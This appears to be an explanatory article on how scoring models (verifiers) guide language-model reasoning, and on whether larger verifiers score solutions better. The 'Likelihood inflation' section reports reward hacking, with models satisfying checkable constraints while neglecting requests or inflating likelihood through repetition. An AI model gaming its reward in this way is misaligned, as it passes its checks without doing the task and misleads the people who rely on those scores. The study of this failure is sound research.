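# How the strength of a scoring model affects verifier-guided reasoning

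## What does a scoring model do in verifier-guided reasoning?

Verifier-guided reasoning is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. One model, the generator, writes several solutions to a problem. A second model, the scoring model (usually called a verifier), gives each solution a score that estimates how likely it is to be correct, and a fixed rule uses the scores to produce a single answer. The scoring model is given only the problem and the proposed solution, not the correct answer. It is usually a language model too, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the generator scores its own solutions.

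Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) developed an early and influential version of verifier-guided reasoning in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a scoring model to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, they drew 100 solutions from a generator model and returned the highest-scoring one. When the generator and scoring model each had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), this procedure slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

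### One problem, ten candidates

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from GSM8K. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and switches to streaming. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% on them by bundling. How much does he save overall? The bundle costs $16, so streaming costs $26 and Tim saves $34. One generated solution ignores the word "each", prices the whole bundle at $8 and gets $42.

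Suppose that a generator writes ten solutions to this problem, in the order below. The scores are illustrative.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | no | 0.30 |
| 2 | $42 | no | 0.40 |
| 3 | $34 | yes | 0.85 |
| 4 | $42 | no | 0.95 |
| 5 | $34 | yes | 0.80 |
| 6 | $42 | no | 0.20 |
| 7 | $34 | yes | 0.70 |
| 8 | $42 | no | 0.60 |
| 9 | $34 | yes | 0.45 |
| 10 | $42 | no | 0.10 |

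A solution counts as "correct" here if its final answer matches the known one. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions the same way, and they note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still count as correct.

### From scores to an answer

A system with no scoring model can still take a majority vote and return the most common answer. In the table, the vote returns the wrong answer, $42, by five votes to four. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) gives this kind of failure as a reason to add a scoring model, which can pick out a correct answer too rare to win a vote.

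The simplest rule that uses scores is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns candidate 4, which is wrong. The scoring model ranks most of the correct solutions well, but best-of-N returns only the top-ranked candidate, so a single badly overrated solution is enough to produce a wrong answer.

Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The four solutions that end in $34 total 2.80 and the five that end in $42 total 2.25, so the vote picks $34, the right answer. Papers differ in what they call these methods. For example, *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "best-of-N" to mean score-weighted voting.

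Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time until one scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops at candidate 3 and returns $34. Half of the candidates in the table pass this threshold, so a similar system would need about two draws on average. At a threshold of 0.9, only one candidate in ten passes, so it would need about ten draws on average, and the candidate that passes is wrong. How often each rule returns a wrong answer over many problems depends on the scoring model's error rates and the number of candidates.

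All of these rules apply only to complete solutions. Step-by-step search also scores prefixes, which consist of the problem and the reasoning steps written so far. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) describe the standard form, beam search, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The generator produces K prefixes, the scoring model ranks them, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring ones. The generator then extends each of these in K/b different ways, which brings the total back to K, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

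Suppose K = 4 and b = 2, and the four prefixes give prices of $16, $8, $8 and $20 for Tim's bundle. The correct price is $16. If the $16 prefix ranks in the top two, half of the next round of steps starts from the correct price. If the two $8 prefixes rank highest, the search discards the only correct prefix, and no later score can recover it.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sorting finished solutions and using search. Sorting keeps the variety of the solutions, but it cannot help when the generator hardly ever writes a correct one. Search can steer the generator towards correct solutions, but noisy scores can concentrate all the effort on a few wrong paths.

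### Kinds of scoring model

One kind of scoring model, the outcome reward model, learns from whole solutions, each labeled right or wrong. Another, the process reward model, learns from a label on every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A program can assign outcome labels by comparing final answers, but the researchers paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

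The outcome label for the $42 solution shows only that something went wrong, while the process label identifies the line that treats $10 × 80% as the price of the whole bundle. Ranking finished solutions with a process reward model still requires one score per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. For example, steps scored 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95 give a solution score of about 0.56.

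A step score can estimate either whether the step is correct or the chance that a solution continuing from this prefix ends in the right answer. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a step that merely restates the problem can score highly for correctness while the prefix remains unlikely to lead to the right answer. They therefore train a separate predictor of that likelihood. For each training prefix, they sample ten continuations and use the share that reach the correct answer as the target.

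Scoring models also differ in what they output. Many have a scoring head, a small addition to a language model that reads the solution and returns a number. Cobbe and colleagues' scoring head has only two parameters of its own, which shift and scale the model's output for one reserved token (tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read and write). A generative verifier instead writes a check of the solution and ends with a verdict such as "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability the model assigns to the verdict token. This is one of several ways to turn a language model's likelihoods into a score.

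For Tim's problem, Zhang and colleagues report that a scoring head gave the $42 solution a score of 0.999. Their generative verifier, which writes out its check, recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mismatch, and gave the same solution an average score of 0.0015 over repeated checks. They chose this example to illustrate their method, so it shows how a written check can help but is little evidence of how often it does. Written checks also take far more computation than producing a single number. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes scoring heads as lightweight but narrow in domain, and generative verifiers as better suited to complex checks.

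### How to measure a scoring model

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four correct candidates in the table pass, so the true positive rate is 75%. Two of the six incorrect ones also pass, so the false positive rate is 33%. Three of the five candidates that pass are correct.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure the practical benefit of verification as the verification gain. Picking at random from the five candidates that pass, instead of from all ten, raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

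Both error rates depend on the threshold. At 0.65, candidate 8 drops out, which halves the false positive rate to 17% without losing any correct candidates. At 0.9, the true positive rate is zero. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it measures discrimination, the ability to score correct candidates above incorrect ones. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines this area as the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table contains 24 such pairs, and the correct candidate scores higher in 19 of them, which gives an area of 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

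Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely the scores match the actual probability that a candidate is correct. The five candidates that score above 0.5 average 0.78, but only 60% of them are correct. The five below average 0.29, and 20% are correct, so the scores are too high. Multiplying every score by 0.75 brings the averages to about 0.59 and 0.22, close to the actual shares of correct candidates, without changing the order of the candidates. Best-of-N and score-weighted voting still return the same answers, but rejection sampling with the same threshold of 0.5 now rejects candidate 8, whose score falls to 0.45.

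Conversely, a scoring model that gave every candidate 0.40 would be perfectly calibrated on these ten but useless for choosing among them.

Ten candidates are far too few to measure calibration reliably, so researchers pool scores over many problems. But pooling can overstate how well a scoring model distinguishes correct candidates from incorrect ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found an area under the curve of 0.79 over all tasks but 0.75 within single tasks. All candidates for easier tasks tended to get higher scores, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help choose between candidates for the same task.

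### Three meanings of "strong"

Papers often compare "strong" and "weak" verifiers, but strength can mean at least three different things. The first is size, the number of parameters. The second is solving ability, the share of problems a model gets right when it solves them itself. Zhou and colleagues measure this by prompting each scoring model to generate solutions and counting correct answers over 64 attempts per problem. The third is scoring accuracy, how well the model tells right solutions from wrong ones.

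Even scoring accuracy is defined in different ways. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) defines "verifier strength" as the share of incorrect candidates that a verifier rejects, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. This is one minus the false positive rate. A verifier that rejected every candidate would get a perfect score, so the measure needs to be reported with the true positive rate. Zhou and colleagues average the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of incorrect candidates rejected, and call the result balanced accuracy. For the table at a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy is 71%.

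There are good reasons to expect the three properties to rise together. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same problems, the largest solved significantly more of them. Solving ability should also help with scoring, because generative verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. Zhou and colleagues found that when verifiers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, the verifier's own reference answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases.

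A model's ability to solve problems is only loosely linked to its ability to score solutions. Checking can be much easier than solving. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorization takes far less effort than finding them. Training also matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters as generative verifiers, and these selected better GSM8K solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was only prompted to verify. Uscidda and colleagues tested step-by-step methods on MATH problems, where a process reward model with 7 billion parameters led to slightly higher final accuracy than a general-purpose model with 70 billion that was asked whether each step was correct. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because only the smaller model was trained for scoring, but both show that parameter count is a poor substitute for measuring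 scoring accuracy.

### What a better scoring model could change

Iyengar splits the chance of success into two factors: the probability that at least one candidate is correct, and the probability that the system selects a correct one if one exists. A scoring model that sees only finished solutions can affect only the second factor, but better selection can still raise accuracy a lot. With many samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at least one solution was correct on 98% of a set of MATH problems, while majority voting stayed near 43%. A perfect scoring model would raise accuracy to 98%. In step-by-step search, the scores also influence what the generator writes next, so the scoring model could raise or lower the first factor too, depending on how good it is.

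It is harder to say whether a larger scoring model gets any closer to perfect. In an early test, Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the scoring model separately. A large generator with a small scoring model did significantly better than a small generator with a large scoring model, and they suspected that their scoring models often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Both sizes differ between these two setups, so the comparison doesn't show what a larger scoring model adds to a given generator. A cleaner test gives every scoring model the same candidates from the same generator, as Lightman and colleagues did when they compared outcome and process reward models. The same method could measure what improves, and by how much, when a larger scoring model replaces a smaller one.

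## How does a language model's likelihood become a score for a reasoning step?

A scoring model's size can affect reasoning only through its scores, which are computed from probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it.

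These probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, not whether it is correct. To score a reasoning step, a researcher must choose a piece of text whose probability can serve as a proxy for correctness, and four choices are common.

| Score | Text whose probability counts | What the score estimates | Needs the known answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | "1" or "0", written after the step | How likely a verdict of "correct" is | No |
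| Graded score | Each rating on a scale, such as 1 to 5 | The average rating | No |
| Text likelihood | The step itself | How predictable the step is | No |
| Answer likelihood | A reference answer, placed after the reasoning | How strongly the reasoning leads to that answer | Yes |

### Verdict tokens and graded scores

The most direct method is to ask. The scoring model reads the problem, the steps so far and a request to write "1" if the latest step is correct and "0" if it is not. The score compares the logits of the two replies:

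score = e^(logit of "1") / (e^(logit of "1") + e^(logit of "0"))

With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 5.0 and 3.5 also give 0.82.

The formula ignores every token except "1" and "0". Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.45, "0" a probability of 0.10, and other openings such as "The" the remaining 0.45. The two-way comparison gives a score of 0.82, but the probability of "1" is only 0.45. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes a third convention, in which the model writes its verdict first. If it writes "1", the score is the probability of "1". If it writes "0", the score is one minus the probability of "0". All three conventions agree when "1" and "0" together have nearly all the probability. In this example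 they disagree, and the third would give a written "0" a score of 0.90 but a written "1" only 0.45.

A verdict-token score estimates how often "1" would follow a text like the one being scored. If the model has learned from accurate verdicts, the score should be close to the probability that the step is correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this, however, and calibration may differ between small and large models.

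A graded prompt asks for a rating instead, for example from 1 to 5. The simplest way to read it is to take the most probable rating, but then any two candidates that both get a 5 are tied. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the expected value, which multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

score = 1 × p("1") + 2 × p("2") + 3 × p("3") + 4 × p("4") + 5 × p("5")

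Here are two candidates with illustrative probabilities:

| Candidate | p("3") | p("4") | p("5") | Most probable rating | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.6 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 5 | 4.9 |

The expected value separates the two. When Kwok and colleagues rated one pair of database solutions 100 times, the most probable rating produced 88 ties, and using the expected value removed all of them.

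On a scale with only two grades, 0 and 1, the expected value is the probability of "1", so the verdict-token score is a special case. On a longer scale, the expected value is not a probability, even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so candidate A's rescaled score of 0.90 doesn't mean that A has a 90% chance of being correct. The average also hides how divided the ratings are. It is 3 whether the model puts all its probability on 3 or splits it evenly between 1 and 5, although the split better describes a calculation that is either right or wrong.

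### The likelihood of the step's own text

A scoring model can also score a step without any question about it. It reads the problem and the earlier steps, and the score is the likelihood of the step that the generator wrote. Because a product of probabilities shrinks with every added token, researchers usually average the logarithms instead:

average log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

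Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If a four-token step has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, its likelihood is 0.32 and its average log-likelihood is −0.28. An eight-token step that repeats these probabilities has a likelihood of only 0.10 but the same average log-likelihood. Perplexity expresses the average on another scale, as e raised to the power of minus the average log-likelihood. Both steps have a perplexity of 1.33, and lower values mean more predictable text.

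This score measures how predictable a step is, not whether it is correct. A step that restates the problem scores high even though it adds nothing, and a correct but unusual idea scores low. Common mistakes are also predictable. In Tim's streaming problem, the wrong answer, $42, appeared more often among the candidates than the right one, so it won the majority vote. If the candidates reflect the generator's probabilities, $42 also has a higher total likelihood than the right answer, summed over all the solutions that reach each one.

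Some training methods nonetheless reward a model for writing text to which it already assigns a high probability. Yang and colleagues say this works only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of the probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. They report that even then, continued training can make the model overconfident and its reasoning worse.

### Likelihood inflation

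Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how much likelihood and quality can diverge. They trained models on requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A model rewarded only for passing these checks learns to meet the constraints and neglect the request. The researchers therefore tried adding a bonus proportional to e^(average log-likelihood) to the reward for any response that met at least one constraint. A frozen copy of the original model computed the response's likelihood given the request without the constraints.

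The bonus raised the average log-likelihood of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from −1.50 to −0.68, which means that the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%. But the responses' quality rating, given by another language model on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.71 to 0.18. Repetition raises the average log-likelihood because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

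The drop may have causes other than the bonus, since training on the program's verdict alone also cut quality, to 2.16, but in the opposite way, with responses shrinking to 152 tokens and their log-likelihood falling to −5.91. A comparison between two other versions isolates the problem better. The method that Yoon and colleagues recommend gives a response a fixed bonus only if its likelihood falls between two reference points, which come from the original model's responses with and without the constraints. This version kept quality at 4.01, with a log-likelihood of −1.42. Removing the upper limit raised log-likelihood to −1.21 but lowered quality to 3.51. An unusually low or high likelihood can therefore be a warning sign, but a higher likelihood is not in itself better.

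These results come from training on instruction following, with a language model as the judge of quality. Choosing among finished solutions optimizes the score less strongly than training does, because the generator does not learn to exploit it, but it still favors whatever scores highest. Best-of-N with average log-likelihood as the score returns the most predictable of the N candidates, which gives repetitive candidates an advantage.

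### Why log-probability reward models depend on wording

Training can turn a response's likelihood into a better score. An implicit reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and its score is the change in a response's log-probability since training began:

score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

The constant β only sets the scale. Dividing by the earlier probability partly solves the predictability problem, because a bland sentence gets no credit for having been probable all along.

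Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this kind of score with one from a scoring head, which works from the model's internal representation of the whole response. The two kinds of reward model differed only in how they computed the score. Both started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the same training objective, which rewards a wider gap between the two responses' scores.

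In a small controlled test, models learned to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, from four fixed wordings of each. The models with a scoring head and the implicit models both ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a scoring head were still right every time, but the implicit models were right in only about 2% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

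This happens because a training update affects other responses differently in the two kinds of model. With a scoring head, an update that raises one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so the scores of paraphrases rise too. In an implicit model, the score is built from token probabilities, which must add up to one at each position. Raising the probability of one word therefore lowers the probability left for the alternatives, and a synonym is often among the likeliest of these. Razin and colleagues derive this effect mathematically, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed, and they find the same pattern in experiments that update the whole model.

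Larger tests covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each kind of reward model scored the better response higher.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Scoring head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
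| Math | A different math dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models are weaker only when the wording changes. When the subject changes, they do about as well as the scoring heads or better. After training on chat, implicit models beat the scoring heads by ten percentage points on math and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage.

Another theory is that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the model with a scoring head (98.0%), yet it could not produce a single valid route itself. The result rules out the theory for this task and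 shows that a model can score solutions accurately without being able to produce them.

Scores based on verdict tokens do not have this weakness. When Razin and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the results were similar to those from a scoring head. A plausible reason is that the verdict is the same token however the candidate phrases its reasoning.

### The likelihood of a known answer

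Answer likelihood shifts attention from the step to its consequences. The model reads the problem and the reasoning, and the score is the probability it then gives to a reference answer:

score = p(reference answer, given the problem and the reasoning)

This method is used mainly in training, where the answer to each problem is already known, and it removes the need for a separate scoring model. VeriFree, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, uses exactly this probability as its reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to this reward.

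One method scores a piece of reasoning by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from one unlikely token. That token may be unlikely only because the model would have used a synonym. The averages, 0.54 and 0.55, are nearly equal.

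RLPR also subtracts the score that the same answer gets without reasoning. If the average is 0.80 with the reasoning and 0.55 without it, the final score is 0.25. Negative results count as zero. The subtraction stops easily guessed answers from making every solution look good. Yang and colleagues caution that it adjusts for a baseline but does not show that the reasoning caused the increase.

As a training signal, answer likelihood works about as well as checking final answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLPR and reached an average of 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based checks and 52.0% for a system that used a separately trained scoring model. VeriFree reached 49.4% when they reproduced it on the same base model. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared the log-likelihood of the answer with a right-or-wrong reward on identical training data.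 Average accuracy on math and science was practically the same, at 31.49% and 31.48%. On general-knowledge benchmarks, likelihood reached 36.37% and the right-or-wrong reward reached 34.56%. These figures measure how well the trained models perform, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the scores are.

Answer likelihood has three limits as a way to score reasoning steps. The most basic is that it can be computed only when the answer is already known. A system solving a new problem therefore cannot use it to choose between candidates, although it can use a scoring model that learned from such scores.

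Answer likelihood also gives too little credit when there are several ways to write the answer. Suppose that after sound reasoning the model gives "$34" a probability of 0.60 and "34 dollars" a probability of 0.35. If the reference is "34 dollars", the score is 0.35, even though the model puts 95% of its probability on correct answers. RLPR's averaging reduces the penalty for a single unexpected word, but it does not add up the probabilities of different wordings. Strict matching can be harsher because it rejects a correct solution if the final answer has the wrong form, whereas RLPR replaces the generated answer with the reference before computing the score.

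A natural way to score a step is by how much it raises the probability of the right answer. For individual steps, the most important limitation of this score is that it measures whether a step helps, not whether it is true. Suppose a solution to Tim's problem has two false steps, first that the bundle costs $18 and then that Netflix costs $8. The errors cancel out, so the solution still reaches the correct streaming total of $26 and the right answer of $34. The first error probably lowers the probability of the right answer and the second restores it, so the second false step would get a good score. A true but irrelevant remark would get a score close to zero.

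### Veracity Search

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses the known answer to help judge whether each step is true. Its method, Veracity Search, labels each step of a solution true or false and looks for the set of labels that best fits both the steps and the correct answer. It combines verdict tokens with answer likelihood.

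The method lays out the problem, the steps, a label for each step and then the correct answer as one text. A language model supplies the joint likelihood of the labels and the answer:

joint likelihood = p(labels, given the problem and steps) × p(answer, given the problem, steps and labels)

The first factor is high when the labels look right on their own. The second is high when the labels make the correct answer easy to predict, for instance by marking as false the steps that point to a different answer. A false step no longer has to lower the correct answer's probability, because the model can discount a step labeled "false".

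An example solution to Tim's problem has three steps: the bundle costs $8 (false), Netflix costs $10 (true), so Tim saves $42 (false). The correct answer is $34. The table shows four of the eight possible sets of true/false labels, with illustrative probabilities.

| Labels for steps 1, 2 and 3 | p(labels) | p($34, given the labels) | Joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
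| false, true, true | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| false, true, false | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| false, false, false | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

When the language model scores only the steps, the most probable set of labels marks every step as true, because the solution reads well. But the correct set becomes the most probable when the answer is included.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of step labels given the answer is its joint likelihood with the answer divided by the sum of these likelihoods over all possible sets. A solution with N steps has 2^N possible sets, which is 128 for seven steps and 8,192 for thirteen. But the sum is the same for every set, so the method can compare sets without computing it.

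The search changes one label at a time:

1. It builds a starting set from left to right, giving each step the label with the higher likelihood while the later labels are still missing.
2. It picks a step at random and flips its label.
3. If the flip raises the joint likelihood, the search keeps it. If not, the search keeps it with probability (new likelihood / old likelihood)^(1/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
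4. It repeats the second and third steps, 200 times in the main experiments, while the temperature falls.

Suppose the search has reached "false, true, false" in the table and tries flipping the second label, which cuts the likelihood to a third. The search would accept this change 58% of the time at a temperature of 2, but almost never at 0.1. Accepting some bad flips early on lets the search leave a set of labels that no single flip can improve but that is not the best overall. When Kim and colleagues held the temperature at 0.1 throughout, the search got stuck in such sets.

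### Does a larger model find more errors?

Kim and colleagues tested Veracity Search on logic problems about invented creatures (ProntoQA), word problems (GSM8K), and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). They started from correct reasoning and made about half of the steps false by negating statements in ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA and changing numbers in GSM8K. The table shows the share of labels the method got right over 1,000 examples per benchmark. Random labels would score about 0.5.

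| Scoring model | ProntoQA | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.948 | 0.614 | 0.836 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.964 | 0.646 | 0.903 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.910 | 0.711 | 0.935 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.931 |

The larger model scored higher in five of the six comparisons within a model family, by 0.016 to 0.067. The exception is Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.935 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.931. Results vary enough from example to example that this gap could be chance, so the two are tied. Even the tie is uncertain, because the smaller model scored 0.860 on the same benchmark in another of the paper's experiments, with what appears to be the same method. That score would put the larger model clearly ahead.

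A model's family often matters more than its size. On GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On ProntoQA, the smallest Llama model did at least as well as both Qwen models.

The scores differ most between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and Kim and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1.7-billion one on all three benchmarks. The smaller model scored 0.713 on ProntoQA and 0.657 on GSM8K, while the larger scored 0.980 on CommonsenseQA. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised the ProntoQA score by almost 0.20, but going from 4 to 8 billion raised it by only 0.035. That looks like diminishing returns, at least on a task where the scores are already close to the maximum. On GSM8K, the same two increases in size produced more even gains of 0.054 and 0.040.

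The method of getting a score from the model made a bigger difference than the model's size. Kim and colleagues also gave the models the answer and asked them to label all the steps. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.517, 0.534 and 0.524, barely better than random labels. The same 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.980 when the search used its likelihoods. It had the information needed to find the false steps, but asking for labels directly did not elicit it. Both methods had access to the answer, so the answer alone cannot explain the gap.

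Kim and colleagues also tested the method's assumption that sets of labels with fewer mistakes have a higher joint likelihood. They took 100 seven-step problems from each of two benchmarks, computed the likelihood of all 128 possible sets of labels for each problem, and correlated it with the share of correct labels. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

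| Scoring model | ProntoQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The assumption holds reasonably well for all four models, and the correlation is higher for the larger model in three of the four comparisons. But a higher correlation does not reliably mean more accurate labels. On ProntoQA, the larger Llama model has a slightly lower correlation than the smaller one but found more of the errors. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Qwen model has a higher correlation than the smaller one but found no more of the errors. One reason may be that the correlation covers all 128 sets, while the search only has to find a good one near the top.

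### Known answers and planted errors

The scoring model has the correct answer in these tests, so the size effects above might not carry over to verifier-guided reasoning when the answer is unknown.

Kim and colleagues get around this by running the search on problems with known answers and then fine-tuning a model to predict the resulting labels without seeing the answer. After training on 5,000 ProntoQA examples, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled about 95.5% of steps correctly on new problems, including problems longer than those in its training data, compared with about 66% without this training. Both figures come from the same kind of puzzle used in training, so they are weak evidence of how well the skill transfers to other subjects.

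Second, most of the errors were planted, and some are easy to spot from their form. Several of the altered CommonsenseQA steps open with "Not true:" or "Incorrect:", and one includes the false claim that option B is not "salad", which is how the question lists it. In the GSM8K examples, the later steps often stay the same after a number is changed, whereas a real mistake usually carries through to the steps that depend on it. The lower scores on GSM8K suggest that errors are harder to find when the scoring model has to redo a calculation, which Kim and colleagues also suspect.

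One test used mistakes that a model made by itself. Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions, and GPT-4.1, a more capable model, supplied the reference labels. Veracity Search matched 92% of these labels on ProntoQA and 86% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 74% and 59% for a direct request. It matched every label in a solution for 50% of solutions on ProntoQA and 59% on CommonsenseQA, while the direct request never did. These results are encouraging, but GPT-4.1's labels may contain mistakes, and the test did not compare scoring models of different sizes.

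Better labels also improved answers only slightly. Kim and colleagues used a fine-tuned model to flag false steps in Qwen3-4B's ProntoQA solutions, negated those steps, and had Qwen3-4B answer again from the corrected reasoning. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.0%. When they used a direct request to flag steps instead, accuracy fell to 69.7% because some of the negated steps had been correct.

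## Are a larger model's probability estimates more accurate?

In most of the Veracity Search comparisons, the larger of two models from the same family labeled more steps correctly. A simple argument suggests this should hold in general. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by minimizing log loss, which is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones. Larger models reach a lower log loss, so their probabilities should be more accurate.

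The argument that larger models give more accurate probabilities works well for the next token of ordinary text, but is weaker for the probability that a reasoning step is correct. "More accurate" can mean better calibrated or better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones, and model size affects the two differently.

### Why log loss favors accurate probabilities

The log loss of a prediction depends only on the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

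log loss = −log(probability given to the actual outcome)

Log loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.9 for the actual outcome gives a log loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303 nats.

Suppose that 70% of steps of a certain kind are correct. A scoring model that gives each of them a score of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. Raising the score to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.765, because the 30% of steps that are wrong are penalized much more heavily. Lowering it to 0.5 increases the loss to 0.693. The expected loss is lowest when the score is 0.7, the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

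The link between size and loss is also well established. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the loss of public models on recent web text. Their figures imply that within one family, Pythia, loss fell from about 1.28 bits per byte of text at 14 million parameters to about 0.70 at 12 billion. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.)

### Two ways to lower the loss

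A lower loss doesn't show what has improved. Ravanbakhsh and his coauthors split the expected loss into three parts:

expected log loss = irreducible loss + missed information + calibration error

The irreducible loss is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, since many different words could come next in most texts. Missed information is information in the context about the outcome that the model's prediction does not reflect. Calibration error is the extra loss from giving probabilities that differ from the actual frequencies.

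Here are three scoring models that judge the same set of steps, 60% of which are correct. The numbers are illustrative.

| Scoring model | Scores | Share of steps correct | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 for every step | 60% | 0.673 |
| Sorting | 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 90% and 30% | 0.468 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 for half, 0.1 for half | 90% and 30% | 0.617 |

If the steps are calculations, the problem and the step together determine whether the step is correct, so the irreducible loss is zero. The flat model is perfectly calibrated, so its whole loss of 0.673 nats comes from missed information. The sorting model is also perfectly calibrated, but its loss from missed information is only 0.468 nats. The overconfident model divides the steps into the same two groups as the sorting model, so it has the same 0.468 nats of loss from missed information, plus 0.149 nats from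 calibration error.

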